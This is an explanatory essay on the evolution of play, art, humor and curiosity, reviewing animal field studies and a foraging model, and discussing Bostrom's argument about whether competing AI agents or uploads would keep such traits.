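# Play, art, humor and curiosity: why they evolved and whether competing AI agents would keep them

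## Why behavior with no obvious use evolved, and why it might not last

Play, art, humor and idle curiosity take time and energy but bring no obvious return in food, safety or offspring. Young mammals chase and wrestle, and people sing, dance, tell jokes and look into things that will never affect them. Biologists have argued since the nineteenth century about why such behavior evolved. A newer question is whether it would survive among competing AI agents, which might do the same jobs without it.

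Play takes time and can harm the animal. Webber and Lee (2020), in *Play in Elephants*, watched wild and captive elephant calves up to the age of five and found that social play took up 3 to 9 percent of their active time on average, and other play a further 1 to 11 percent. They also list harms that field biologists have measured in other species: play slows the growth of pronghorn fawns and Assamese macaques, chimpanzees catch diseases from their playmates, and an animal absorbed in a game may miss a predator. Yet Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, reports play in many mammals and birds and in some turtles, lizards, fish, octopuses and insects. He remarks that people and other animals often play more frequently than they fight, have sex or eat.

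### Selection, fitness and function

Natural selection makes these drawbacks puzzling. Individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. A type's fitness is how well it multiplies relative to other types in a given environment, so the same type can have high fitness in one environment and low in another.

Crickets in Hawaii are an unusually clear example. The males attract females by rubbing their wings together to make a song. An introduced fly also follows the song and leaves larvae that burrow into the singer and usually kill him. In *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) played cricket song in 489 ten-minute trials at 11 sites and attracted 415 flies, while an equal number of silent traps attracted one. Mutant males whose wings make almost no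 sound have spread under this pressure. In one population on Kauai, one silent type went from none of the males to more than 95 percent in about 20 to 30 generations, according to *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets*.

Rayner and colleagues estimate that escaping the fly multiplies a silent male's fitness by about 2.08 on average, while losing matings multiplies it by 0.61, a figure they take from an earlier field study. Together, the two effects multiply his fitness by about 1.27. But the combined multiplier is only 0.61 at one site on Kauai, where 36 playbacks drew a single fly, and 2.26 at another site on the same island. These are approximations that rest on assumptions about life span and the course of infection, but the direction of selection clearly changes from place to place.

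The function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection kept it. Cricket song attracts both females and flies, but its function is to attract females. A by-product is a trait that exists because it comes with another trait, as the redness of blood comes with the molecule that carries oxygen. A behavior can also outlast its function. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* discusses animals that stay wary after the pressure from predators has eased. But conspicuous sexual signals, which use energy and attract enemies, often disappear.

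Explanations of why play, art, humor and curiosity evolved fall into five broad families. In practice accounts, which go back to Karl Groos in the 1890s, the young rehearse skills they will need as adults. In signal accounts, a song or a joke is a display of health or wit that a weaker individual could not manage. In bonding accounts, playing or singing together builds trust and cooperation. In exploration accounts, individuals have a drive to seek out new things, which is useful because some of what they learn turns out to matter. In by-product accounts, selection did not favor the behavior for itself, and it is a side effect of something else, such as spare energy or a brain that evolved for other work.

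The first four families all require a benefit large enough to outweigh the disadvantages, as Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) state in *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*. This is hard to show for practice, since doing the real thing is usually better practice than playing at it. Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, built a model to test whether play could still be worthwhile. In the model, a young mammal chooses at each step between foraging, playing and resting. In the standard settings, play uses 3 units of energy and brings in no food, while foraging uses 2 units. Each step of play has a 0.5 probability of improving the animal's skill, compared with 0.8 for foraging. The best plan still includes play under a variety of conditions.

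Animals in the model play largely because play is safer than foraging, which in the standard settings carries ten times the risk of death by predator. In the two versions where play improves foraging or escape from predators, play falls below 5 percent of the animal's time once foraging becomes safe enough. Mallpress and Špinka assume that play teaches something, so their result is that the benefits of practice could outweigh its drawbacks. Field data are needed to determine whether this is why animals play.

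### Burghardt's criteria for play

None of this helps much without a way to tell play from other behavior. For a long time observers relied on whether an animal looked as if it was having fun, which works tolerably for puppies and badly for fish. Burghardt proposed five criteria, and a behavior has to meet all of them, each in at least one respect:

1. It is not fully functional in the form or context where it occurs. Some part of it contributes nothing to current survival.
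2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable, rewarding or autotelic, which means done for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version of the same behavior. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or precocious, or the animal may change the order or the target of its movements.
4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigid form, during at least part of its development.
5. It starts when the animal is fed, healthy and free of severe stress and of strong competing drives, though mild stress such as boredom may encourage it.

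Ball rolling by bumblebees meets the criteria for play. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues gave 45 bees a clear path from their nest to a feeder, with small wooden balls off to one side. The bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times. The balls never yielded food, and most of the bees kept rolling them on later days, after they had found the feeder. In a separate experiment, bees encountered balls in a chamber of one color and none in a chamber of another. When later offered both chambers empty, they tended to choose the color where the balls had been, which suggests that rolling was itself a reward. The bees made no feeding, mating or stinging movements while on a ball. Rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds, so the action was not a fixed routine, and the bees always had food available. Burghardt, who was not involved in the study, told National Geographic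 that it included one of the best experiments on animal play.

Galpayage Dona and colleagues contrast play with the pacing of a captive bear. Pacing is also repetitive and useless, but it fails the fourth criterion because the bear takes the same number of steps each time and puts its feet in the same places, and it fails the fifth because the habit is a sign of stress.

Some cases are doubtful. In an interview for *Recess* (Akst, 2010), the octopus researcher Jennifer Mather said she would not call it play if an octopus shot water at a floating bottle once or twice, but two of her animals kept going for about 20 shots. In the same article, Bernd Heinrich thinks that finding play in turtles and wasps stretches the idea, and Judy Diamond points out that play with objects is hard to separate from plain exploration. Play is even harder to identify in software, since it is unclear what "fed"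 or "relaxed" would mean for a language model.

Burghardt's criteria for play don't settle whether it has a function, since behavior with no immediate use may become useful years later, or never. He concludes that play has no single evolutionary origin and no single function, and perhaps no function at all.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even if play, art and humor were useful in the past, very little follows about the future. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) disputes the comfortable view that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it produced minds and culture.

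Bostrom first argues that our tastes suited past conditions and already suit present ones poorly, a mismatch he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly any men do, because people want sex and children to bring up, and have no great desire for reproduction in the abstract.

People can afford activities with no obvious use because average income is well above subsistence. Humans reproduce slowly and often choose small families, so the economy has long grown faster than the population. Artificial intelligences could change this, and so could uploads, which are human minds running as software after a detailed brain scan. Both could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood. A population of uploads might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so without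 limits on copying, average income would fall toward the bare cost of running each mind.

At that point, even a small use of resources matters. If agents without hobbies multiply 1 percent faster per generation, and the two types start out equal in number, they will outnumber those with hobbies a hundred to one after about 460 generations, or about fifteen months at one generation a day.

Bostrom calls this result "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He writes that the activity that maximizes fitness in the future may be nonstop, repetitive drudgery, aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some measure of output. The workers might well be conscious, but their world would have lost most of what people live for: humor, love, games, art, friendship and scientific discovery. In a companion scenario, uploads hand over one mental function after another to specialized modules, until there may be no conscious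 being left. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and still spend resources on things they enjoy for their own sake. He considers whether such enjoyments could survive as displays of quality that consume resources, like a peacock's tail, and gives three reasons for doubt.

Eudaemonic agents could lose in two ways. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, as outcompeted species usually do. Or they might survive indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of all wealth shrinks toward zero. Bostrom regards this milder outcome as a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported far more good lives. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue somewhere, and less about how many there could have been, will find this outcome much easier to accept.

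His remedy is to change the conditions that determine which types of agent do well. He doubts that anyone could prevent work-only agents from arising, since learning, self-improvement and new combinations of mental parts can all produce them, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure for an advantage. But laws and institutions already influence which types do well, and a society could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidize minds that keep their enjoyments. He does not expect a free market to achieve this by itself, because powerful rivals may steal, the values of eudaemonic agents may drift over time, and each individual will leave it to others to pay for preserving the type. One country could not do it alone either, because less scrupulous countries would outgrow it. He concludes that the remedy needs a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power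 at the top, which might be a world government, a single machine or a moral code that enforces itself. He concedes that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

Bostrom presents this only as a possibility, and he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution will go this way by default. He also suggests that in a struggle for resources, some eudaemonic agents might escape this outcome by joining the winning coalition early, on terms that protect them permanently.

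The argument is strongest for traits that are pure waste, because an agent that spends resources for no benefit will fall behind if competition is hard enough. But the scenario depends on the unproven assumption that curiosity and play are waste. An agent that gives up its curiosity saves some effort but may miss a discovery that its rival makes. Whether a trait is wasteful could easily vary from trait to trait.

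### How engineered agents differ from animals

Bostrom's competitors are uploads and machines, while the biology of play is based on animals that nobody designed. The most obvious difference is that programs can be copied. Each young predator has to learn to hunt, but a copy of a trained program starts with everything the original had learned, so one round of practice might be enough for a million agents.

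Bostrom expects auditors to inspect AI agents directly to verify qualities that animals have to prove by display, provided that someone can understand the agents' workings well enough. When the same genes produce a useful trait and a useless one, natural selection has trouble removing only the useless one. A designer may be able to cut a useless trait out of an AI agent, or to assemble a mind from parts of several others. But Bostrom warns that recombined parts may interact in ways no one predicts, so a by-product could be as hard to remove from a program as from an animal.

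Developers can also pool the experience of AI agents by collecting the records of thousands of copies and training one model on all of them. Animals learn a little by watching each other and people learn a great deal through language, but neither can directly acquire the skills another has built through practice. If agents pool what they learn, a few of them might do the exploring for everyone.

Play and humor might still last among AI agents. Copying an agent exactly would preserve its sense of humor as faithfully as its skill at arithmetic. People also choose which systems to build and buy, so if they prefer an assistant that makes them laugh, humor raises its fitness.

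Whether a trait would last among competing AI agents depends partly on whether the need it meets persists. An agent that arrives fully trained may have nothing left to practice, while an agent in a changing world still has things to find out. It also depends on whether the trait remains the way to meet that need. Male crickets sing to attract mates, and they need mates as much as they ever did, but at three of the 11 sites in Hawaii none of them sings any longer.

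An agent that kept one of these traits might no longer enjoy it for its own sake. A program could explore because it is scheduled to, or joke because customers pay for jokes, without enjoying either. Bostrom notes that evolution could eventually replace people's desires for sex and children with a direct desire for reproductive success. People would still have children, but for a different reason. Enjoyment is what Bostrom most wants to preserve, and it is also the hardest thing to observe. Burghardt did not make pleasure a requirement for play because it is so difficult to establish in a turtle or a fish.

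## Meerkats, bears and dolphins: does play make better adults?

It is hard to establish whether an animal enjoys playing, but easier to find out whether it later fights, mates or survives better. Even that can take decades of fieldwork.

Karl Groos's practice hypothesis makes two predictions. The first is that play should resemble the adult behavior of the animal's own species and sex. The second is that the young that play most should later be better at that behavior, and so survive longer or leave more offspring. The zoologist Lynda Sharpe gives examples of the resemblance in Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007): lion cubs stalk and pounce, and antelope fawns gallop and leap. But a cub uses the same body and movements for everything it does, so its play would look like hunting even if it were a by-product. The case for practice therefore depends on the second prediction.

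Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) argue in *Mammalian play* that play instead prepares mammals for sudden loss of control, such as a fall or a fright. Players seek out such moments by "self-handicapping": they repeatedly relax control over their movements or put themselves in a bad position, then recover. This "training for the unexpected" should make their movements more versatile and help them stay calm under stress. It could explain play that doesn't rehearse any particular skill. In Scientific American's *So You Think You Know Why Animals Play*, Sharpe describes half-grown elephants squatting at the top of an embankment and sliding down into the elephants below. Adult elephants don't need to slide down banks, but this play could prepare them for the times they lose their footing.

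The three researchers drew 24 predictions from their hypothesis. They expected, for example, that new or unpredictable stimuli would often set off play, and that players would alternate between skilled and helpless movements. If they are right, the benefits of play will appear when something goes wrong, so a study that counts only victories in fights could miss them.

### Sharpe's meerkats

Meerkats are small mongooses that live in groups of up to 50 in southern Africa. They seem ideal for finding benefits of play. One dominant pair produces about 80 percent of a group's pups, so a meerkat that wants to breed usually has to fight for dominance. Group members also rear pups and watch for predators together, so anything that helps them get along better should be valuable too.

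In *Play and social relationships in the meerkat*, Sharpe (2005) tested both kinds of benefit in a wild population in the Kalahari. She spent five years on the work, following 45 pups from eight litters, each in a different group. Only the tails are visible when meerkats wrestle in a ball, so to tell them apart she crawled among them each morning and drew colored rings on their tails with marker pens. The pups differed a good deal in how often they played. In one litter of nine, Mimi played twice as often as her littermates Bandit and Elf.

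Play did not make meerkats better fighters. Pups that wrestled more did not win more play fights or improve faster than those that wrestled less. When the survivors later fought for dominance, their chances of winning were unrelated to how much they had played or how often they had beaten their playmates. Sharpe compared the winners with the littermates they defeated, which removes many differences in upbringing that could skew the result.

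Sharpe found no effect of play on aggression either. Between four and ten weeks of age, pups fight for a place beside the adults that hand out food. She followed each pup and recorded what happened whenever another came within a meter. Mimi attacked her littermates as often as Elf did, and favorite playmates fought each other as often as pups that rarely played together. Even in the ten minutes after a game, the two players were as likely to fight as any other pair. Pregnant dominant females bully the other females in their group, and they also bullied those that had played with them.

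Sharpe measured bonding by recording how often each animal fed younger pups, babysat, stood guard and cleared out burrows, and when it left home. Frequent players did no more of this work and stayed no longer than others. Bandit became the most dedicated babysitter in his group and stayed until he was three, while the very playful Goblin left at eleven months. Meerkats usually leave with groupmates of the same sex, and those in larger parties eat better and are more likely to oust rivals. But young meerkats had played no more with the companions they later left with than with comparable animals they left behind.

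Sharpe reasoned that meerkats would gain so much from these benefits that they would surely get them through play if they could. She concluded that play cannot provide them, and that it is unlikely to do so in any mammal. This is a strong argument against large benefits of these kinds in meerkats, but extending it to all mammals goes too far, because play could well serve different purposes in a species with a different social life.

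A study of 45 animals could easily miss small benefits. By a standard formula, even if the animals were independent, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.4 or larger, which is strong by the standards of animal behavior. The real limit was probably higher, because littermates are not fully independent and only pups that survived could supply data on adult fights. If play saved the life of one pup in fifty, a sample of 45 would on average contain less than one such pup, yet selection can act on differences of this size over many generations. Detecting a rise in survival from 50 to 55 percent would require roughly 1,560 animals in each of two groups.

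### Hunters and pigs

Like Sharpe's own research, the earlier studies she reviews in her article for Scientific American failed to show that play improves later skills. Young grasshopper mice that pounced and wrestled more were no better at catching crickets, and playful coyote pups were no better at catching prey. Cats raised without toys caught mice as well as cats raised with plenty. In children, researchers have found no definitive long-term benefit of pretend play for creativity, intelligence or emotional control, according to Knowable Magazine's *The puzzle of play*.

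Pigs should fit the practice hypothesis better than most animals, because their play fights closely resemble real ones. Turner, Weller and colleagues (2020) write in *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* that pigs at play push, knock heads and bite much as they would in a real fight, without handicapping themselves. But they rarely injure each other, and the loser is often willing to start again.

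The team filmed 263 piglets for 90 minutes a day on six days before weaning and mapped who played with whom. At eight weeks, each pig met a stranger in an arena contest, and three days later the researchers mixed the pigs into new groups of 12. They counted scratches from bites after the contest, a day after mixing and three weeks after mixing. Piglets invited to play by more partners had fewer scratches after the contest, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred. Piglets with more play partners also tended to have fewer scratches at three weeks, but the trend was weak, and no other measure of a piglet's place in the play network was linked to scratches at any count. The team tested several measures against three counts, so the one clear result is modest evidence.

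Play may instead teach pigs how strong they are. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020) used the same experiment to compare 19 contests between frequent players with 19 between infrequent players. The frequent players had averaged about 41 observed play fights each, and the others about 13. Weller and colleagues expected experienced pigs to assess their opponents and give up early against stronger ones. But the frequent players seemed to assess only themselves, fighting until they reached a limit that depended on their own strength. The infrequent players fitted neither pattern. Sharpe had looked for self-assessment in meerkats and found little sign of it. Weller and colleagues also cite an earlier pig study in which play fighting was associated with more wins for females but fewer for males, which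 is hard to explain if play is simply practice.

### Playful animals that did well

Several field studies have found that animals that play more do better. Young Belding's ground squirrels play-fight for about three weeks. A 2004 study by Scott Nunes and colleagues, which Sharpe summarizes for Scientific American, found that the more playful youngsters kept their balance better on a horizontal stick, and that the more playful females reared more young in their first breeding season. The better balance fits the idea that play trains animals for the unexpected at least as well as the idea that play is practice for fighting. Among feral horses, foals that play more are more likely to survive their first year.

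Yellow-bellied marmots, larger relatives of those squirrels, often play aggressively in their first two years. Researchers in Colorado recorded more than 27,000 social interactions among them, according to The Scientist's *Behavior Brief*, and found that youngsters that ranked higher in play tended to be more dominant later. The finding concerns rank in play rather than the amount of play. Marmots may use play to settle their ranks without serious fights, or the larger and bolder ones may win both in play and in later contests for dominance. Sharpe found no sign that meerkats use play to establish rank.

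In all these results, the playful animals might simply have been stronger animals that would have done well anyway. When a reader of Sharpe's blog raised this possibility, she agreed, in the comments on Mainly Mongoose's *So you think you know why animals play* (2011), and said that a positive result would only have allowed her to write that meerkats may use play to learn to fight. The problem comes partly from the definition of play, since Burghardt's fifth criterion is that play starts when an animal is fed and healthy. *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues, 2002) showed that meerkats play more when researchers give them extra food. A pup with a good mother and plenty to eat will therefore tend to play more and to live longer, even if play does nothing for it.

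This bias makes Sharpe's null results more convincing, because good health should have produced a positive correlation even if play had no effect, and she found none. Play may still have helped the meerkats but used up enough energy, or exposed them to enough danger, to cancel the gain.

Fagen and Fagen (2009), in *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears*, tried to separate the effect of play on survival from the effect of good condition. They used observations from 1985 to 1994 at Pack Creek, a salmon stream on Admiralty Island in Alaska. Young bears that played more were more likely to survive to independence. The Fagens then used regression models, which in effect compare cubs that play different amounts but are otherwise alike. Differences in the cubs' condition, litter size, the salmon supply and the mothers' characteristics did not fully explain the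 association.

This is better evidence than a bare correlation, but a regression can only adjust for what the observers measured. A hidden infection, for example, could make a cub play less in summer and kill it in winter. The benefit also came before the bears were independent, so it can't have come from practice at adult fighting or mating. It could have come from practice at escaping danger, better physical development or a steadier response to stress.

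### Dolphins that rehearse for mating

The best field evidence that play is practice comes from Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Adult males there form alliances that can last for decades. Two or three allies herd a single female, keeping her with them for hours or weeks, and synchronize their movements and calls as they do it. Juveniles play at herding years before they can breed. One plays the female while the others flank it and make contact from the side or below, and they take turns in each role.

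*Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins* (Holmes, Krützen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 32 years of records of the dolphins' companions, behavior and offspring. Juvenile males with stronger bonds, who are likely to become allies, were more likely to synchronize their moves when they played the male role together. When they played with females, the males kept the male role and made "pops", the calls adult males use to tell a female to stay close. Kathryn Holmes, who led the study, writes in the Sarasota Dolphin Research Program's *Playful Young Male Dolphins in Western Australia Grow Up to Have More Offspring* that their pops were more erratic than those of adults. She takes this as a sign that young males need practice.

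The team's final test compared observations of juvenile play from 1998 to 2003 with up to 22 years of genetic paternity data for each male. Males that had spent more time in the male role as juveniles fathered more calves. Few projects could have found this, because males in Shark Bay mature only at 12 to 15 and can live well into their forties, and many juveniles die before adulthood (Smaglik, 2024, *Dolphins Who Practice Courtship When Young Reproduce More as Adults*).

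Good health explains this finding less well than it explains the one about foals, because here one kind of play is linked to success at the adult task it resembles. But a large or dominant juvenile might take the male role more often in play and also win more females later. A sociable juvenile might have more playmates and, as an adult, more allies. *In pop pursuit*, a study of the males' calls, reports that adult males with a more central place in their alliance father more young.

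The dolphins may also be building alliances as they play. *Allied male dolphins use synchronous displays to strengthen social bonds*, a 2025 study of adults, concludes that moving in synchrony helps males bond. In about a third of the bouts, the males had no female with them. If synchrony does the same for juveniles, a game of herding could help them form bonds as well as practice for mating. Holmes and colleagues have not yet established whether play helps males choose their allies, but dolphins are already a reason to doubt Sharpe's claim that play is unlikely to strengthen bonds in any mammal.

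### Rats kept from playing

An experimenter could settle whether play itself makes better adults by preventing some animals from playing and leaving others alone. Sharpe could not do this with wild meerkats, and she doubts that anyone can do it even in captivity without disrupting the rest of the animals' lives, because young mammals are so determined to play.

Researchers usually test the effects of play by housing a young laboratory rat alone. Rats raised this way tend to attack or flee when a social encounter becomes tense. But isolation is itself stressful, and it deprives a rat of companions to sleep against, groom and smell as well as play with. To try to avoid this problem, researchers have housed young rats with companions drugged so that they won't play, and the young rats also overreact as adults. Sharpe's Scientific American article reports that in another experiment, an hour of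 play a day was enough for an otherwise isolated rat to grow up normal.

Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, tried a gentler method. They divided each young pair's cage with a clear plastic barrier that had 98 small holes. The two rats could see, hear and smell each other and touch through the holes, but could not wrestle. The barrier stayed in place from day 26 to day 40 of life in the shorter version of the experiment, and from day 21 to day 45 in the longer version. Other rats lived alone for the same period, and a control group lived in ordinary pairs. Afterward, the separated animals went back to their siblings until the adult tests. The experiments used 196 rats.

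Males deprived of play showed less sexual behavior as adults, were unusually eager for company and fought more. Females showed no change in sexual behavior or sociability, and the team tested aggression only in males. In both sexes, missing play did not affect memory for objects, the ability to recognize a familiar rat, or anxiety in an open arena or a raised maze. In a separate test, while the barrier was still in place, rats had to free a cagemate from a box into which cold water was dripping. Separated rats of both sexes did worse than controls.

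The barrier is a clear improvement on isolation, but it blocks more than play. The rats could not huddle or groom each other normally, and each had only half the cage. Drugged companions allow bodily contact, but they also behave oddly in other ways. These methods have different faults, yet rats raised under any of them have trouble with other rats as adults, so play itself probably matters, at least for males. The normal anxiety scores count against the idea that play makes rats calmer in general. They are weaker evidence against the idea that play trains rats for the unexpected, because neither the arena nor the maze involves a sudden loss of control.

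### Which functions have support

Play may still benefit meerkats despite Sharpe's results. In the rat experiments, researchers compare rats that play with rats that can't, while Sharpe compared meerkats that played a lot with meerkats that played less. If an hour of play a day is enough for a rat, every meerkat pup may also get as much as it needs, and extra play may add little. A field study that relies on natural differences between pups would then miss the benefit, however many pups it followed.

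The best evidence that play is practice for adult life comes from male dolphins, and it concerns mating. The idea that play is practice for fighting has no support in meerkats and very little in pigs. The idea that play strengthens social bonds does not hold for meerkats and is plausible but untested in young dolphins. In male rats, play seems necessary for normal social and sexual behavior, and this is the only one of these findings based on experiments that deprived animals of play. Play probably helps bears survive, but nobody knows how. The most direct evidence that play trains animals for the unexpected is only a correlation between play and balance in young ground squirrels.

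Sharpe favored explanations that her fieldwork could not test. In her thesis, she judged that play most likely promotes the growth of the cerebral cortex, because young rats that play more have faster-growing brains. In her later article, she said she would bet that play tunes an animal's response to stress. In *Animal play and evolution*, Burghardt, Pellis and colleagues (2024) still call play enigmatic, although they think it has been crucial in the evolution of behavior.

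An engineered agent could get its skills by copying another program, without the years a young dolphin spends practicing his pops. But a copied skill at handling surprises might not help much with a kind of surprise that the original program had never encountered.

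## Monkeys that stopped playing: food, predators and the cost of play

John and Janice Baldwin watched troops of squirrel monkeys, which are small American monkeys, under a range of conditions. In some settings the monkeys played for up to three hours a day, but at one natural site the Baldwins saw no social play in ten weeks. A food shortage was the obvious possible explanation, and squirrel monkeys in the laboratory also played less when food was short.

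Troops differ in more than food, so following the same monkeys through a year makes the effect of food easier to see. In eastern Amazonia, young squirrel monkeys spend less of their time playing in the dry season, when fruit is scarce and they spend longer hunting for prey. They may play less to save energy or because they have no time left. Both pressures occur in the dry season, so observation alone can't easily separate them.

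Sharpe and colleagues fed wild meerkats to separate the effects of energy and free time on play. They gave some pups, subadults and adults extra food for 48 weeks, and these animals played more than twice as much as the controls. But extra food also frees a meerkat from hours of foraging, so the team ran a short feeding experiment too. One good meal relieves hunger for a while but adds little to the body's reserves. The amount a pup ate in a day did not predict how much it then played, but its weight gain over six weeks did. They concluded that the fed meerkats played more partly because they had more energy, and that free time alone could not explain the increase.

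They also concluded that play must bring some benefit, since it uses energy that a young meerkat could put toward later breeding. Sharpe spent a long time looking for that benefit in the same species and found none.

### Does play use only spare energy?

Burghardt based his surplus resource theory of the origins of play on this link with food. He proposed that animals play when they have time and energy they cannot put to serious use. Young mammals have this surplus because their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy. Play could therefore have begun with no benefit and acquired its uses later.

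If play uses only leftover energy, it should not slow an animal's growth. Earlier studies seemed to support this, because they found that animals that played more also grew faster. But Berghänel (2016) points out in *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)* that those studies did not account for how much the animals ate. An animal with plenty of food can both grow and play more than a hungry one, even if play takes energy away from growth.

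Berghänel followed 17 young macaques in a Thai forest from birth. He recorded when each first managed each of 38 movement skills, measured their bodies monthly from photographs, and compared the results with records of available food. Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) found in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth* that, after allowing for food, the monkeys that ran, jumped and climbed more in play grew more slowly. Differences in this kind of play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth, even when food was only moderately short.

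The more time an infant macaque spent in active play before acquiring a skill, the earlier it acquired that skill. It matters that the play came first, because otherwise the link might only show that agile monkeys play more. Males played more than females, learned faster and grew less. When food improved, males put most of the extra energy into play, while females put it into growth. Julia Ostner, who led the project, says in Innovations Report's *A childhood dilemma* that young monkeys overexert themselves so much in play that their growth falls behind. Playful macaques may therefore mature later and have fewer offspring, although the team did not follow them long enough to check.

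Seventeen animals are a small sample, and nobody assigned them to play more or less. Still, the result is good evidence against the idea that animals play only with energy left over from growth. It is largely compatible with Burghardt's account of how play originated, since behavior that began as a use for spare energy could later become valuable enough to take energy from growth. But *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate*, a later study of the same group, reports that when macaques had less food, they grew less, played less and learned movement skills more slowly.

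A food shortage can even increase play. Domestic kittens play more when their nursing mothers are fed less, but the mothers shield them from most of the effects.

### Play that mothers pay for

Orangutans also have mothers who carry much of the burden of play. In *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (2024), Kunz, Falkner and colleagues used 1,037 days of observation to track how play changed with age and food among wild young orangutans at Suaq in Sumatra and Tuanan in Borneo. Field teams measured the share of trees bearing fruit each month. The median was 9.8 percent at Suaq and 3.7 percent at Tuanan.

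Social play among orangutans at Tuanan fell by at most a few minutes a day when fruit was scarce, and it never stopped, even during long periods with very little fruit. At Suaq, social play did not change with the fruit supply. Solitary play, such as swinging about or shaking sticks, was unaffected at both sites. Most of young orangutans' play is solitary. Before weaning, they spend about 15 to 45 percent of their time in solitary play and only 0.5 to 1.5 percent in social play.

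The decline at Tuanan was partly due to a lack of partners, because mothers there meet less often when fruit is scarce. But infants also played less with their own mothers, so energy probably mattered too. Kunz and colleagues argue that social play persists because its benefits outweigh its costs even in lean times. A simpler explanation for much of the solitary play is that milk protects infants from the shortage. Solitary play almost disappears around age six or seven, when young orangutans are weaned.

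Infants' social play also takes energy from their mothers. Bornean orangutan females usually raise one infant at a time and live mostly alone, so infants rarely meet. Jacobson, Ashbury and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost*, used 15 years of records from 31 mother–infant pairs at Tuanan. On days when infants played together, their mothers traveled roughly 40 percent farther than on days spent alone with their young, and also fed less. When families met but the infants didn't play, the mothers traveled only about 20 percent farther. Mothers tended to head toward the other family's range the day before, which suggests that many of these meetings were not accidental.

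Sabbi, Kurilla and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological variation in adult social play reveals a hidden cost of motherhood*, analyzed nearly 4,000 bouts of play involving adults, recorded over ten years in a wild chimpanzee population. Adults played more when their diet contained more high-quality fruit. When the diet was poor, most adult play fell to near zero, but mothers kept playing with their offspring. The other adults played again when the fruit improved, so they had not lost the ability or the inclination.

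### Why costly play can still be the best choice

Play that slows growth or makes a mother go hungry can still be worthwhile if the alternatives are worse. In the model described earlier, Mallpress and Špinka compared play with foraging and rest over 200 steps, from when a young mammal can move about by itself until sexual maturity. The animal has energy reserves of 0 to 300 units and ability of 0 to 100 points, and it dies if its reserves run out. For the first 50 steps, until weaning, a parent also supplies 3 units of energy with a probability of 0.7.

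These are the standard values for a single step:

| | Foraging | Play | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Energy gained | 5, with probability 0.7 | none | none |
| Chance of gaining a point of ability | 0.8 | 0.5 | none |
| Risk of death by predator | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

An animal that reaches the end with at least 150 units of energy has enough to breed and scores 1. Any other animal scores 0. In some versions of the model, ability also affects the final score.

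Mallpress and Špinka find the best plan by working backward from the last step, a method called stochastic dynamic programming. At that step, an animal with 149 units will finish with 148 and score nothing if it rests. If it forages, it has about a 0.7 chance of finishing with 152, so it should forage. Once every combination of energy and ability has a value at the last step, the same comparison gives the best choice at the step before, and so on back to the beginning.

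Let V(x, a, t) be the expected final score of an animal with energy x and ability a at step t, if it makes the best choices from then on. For a weaned animal, the value of playing is then:

(1 − 0.0002) × [0.5 × V(x − 3, a + 1, t + 1) + 0.5 × V(x − 3, a, t + 1)]

In words, the animal almost certainly survives the step, uses 3 units of energy and has an even chance of gaining a point of ability. Foraging and resting have similar formulas, and the best choice is the activity with the highest value.

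The benefit of ability varies between versions of the model. In the version that best fits a grazing animal such as a gazelle, ability makes foraging safer. A beginner's risk from predators is 0.005 per step of foraging, 25 times the risk during play. Full ability reduces the foraging risk to 0.0002.

A rough calculation with average values shows how play can help a young gazelle survive. Suppose the gazelle starts with 100 units of energy. If it never plays, it needs about 58 steps of foraging to finish with 150 units, and it can rest the rest of the time. Its chance of dying on the way is about 21 percent. If it plays until weaning, it uses so much energy that it needs about 98 steps of foraging. But it starts foraging with about 25 points of ability and continues to improve, so its chance of dying is only about 19 percent, even though it spends far longer in danger. In the full model,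 which includes luck in finding food, young gazelles that start with 100 units play in all their free time before weaning.

The advantage is small, and changing the numbers can remove it. Play falls below 5 percent of the gazelle's free time if a beginner's risk while foraging is less than 0.0012, about six times the risk of play. The same happens if play uses more than 5 units of energy or has less than a 0.3 chance of teaching anything.

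Play disappears more easily in the version for a predator such as a wildcat, where ability improves hunting. It falls below 5 percent if it uses any more energy than the standard 3 units or teaches any less than the standard 0.5. Play also continues only if beginners succeed at hunting no more than one time in ten. If they succeed more often, they do better to learn by hunting.

Two further versions let ability improve the chance of breeding. One represents animals such as rats that forage alone. Only play teaches them the necessary social skills, so they play even when it uses 14 units of energy a step. The other represents social hunters such as dolphins, which learn those skills better by foraging together than by playing. Play is a safer way to learn, though, and it survives at up to 12 units a step. This result depends on a score that ignores any energy above 150 units. If extra reserves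 also improve breeding, the dolphins hardly play.

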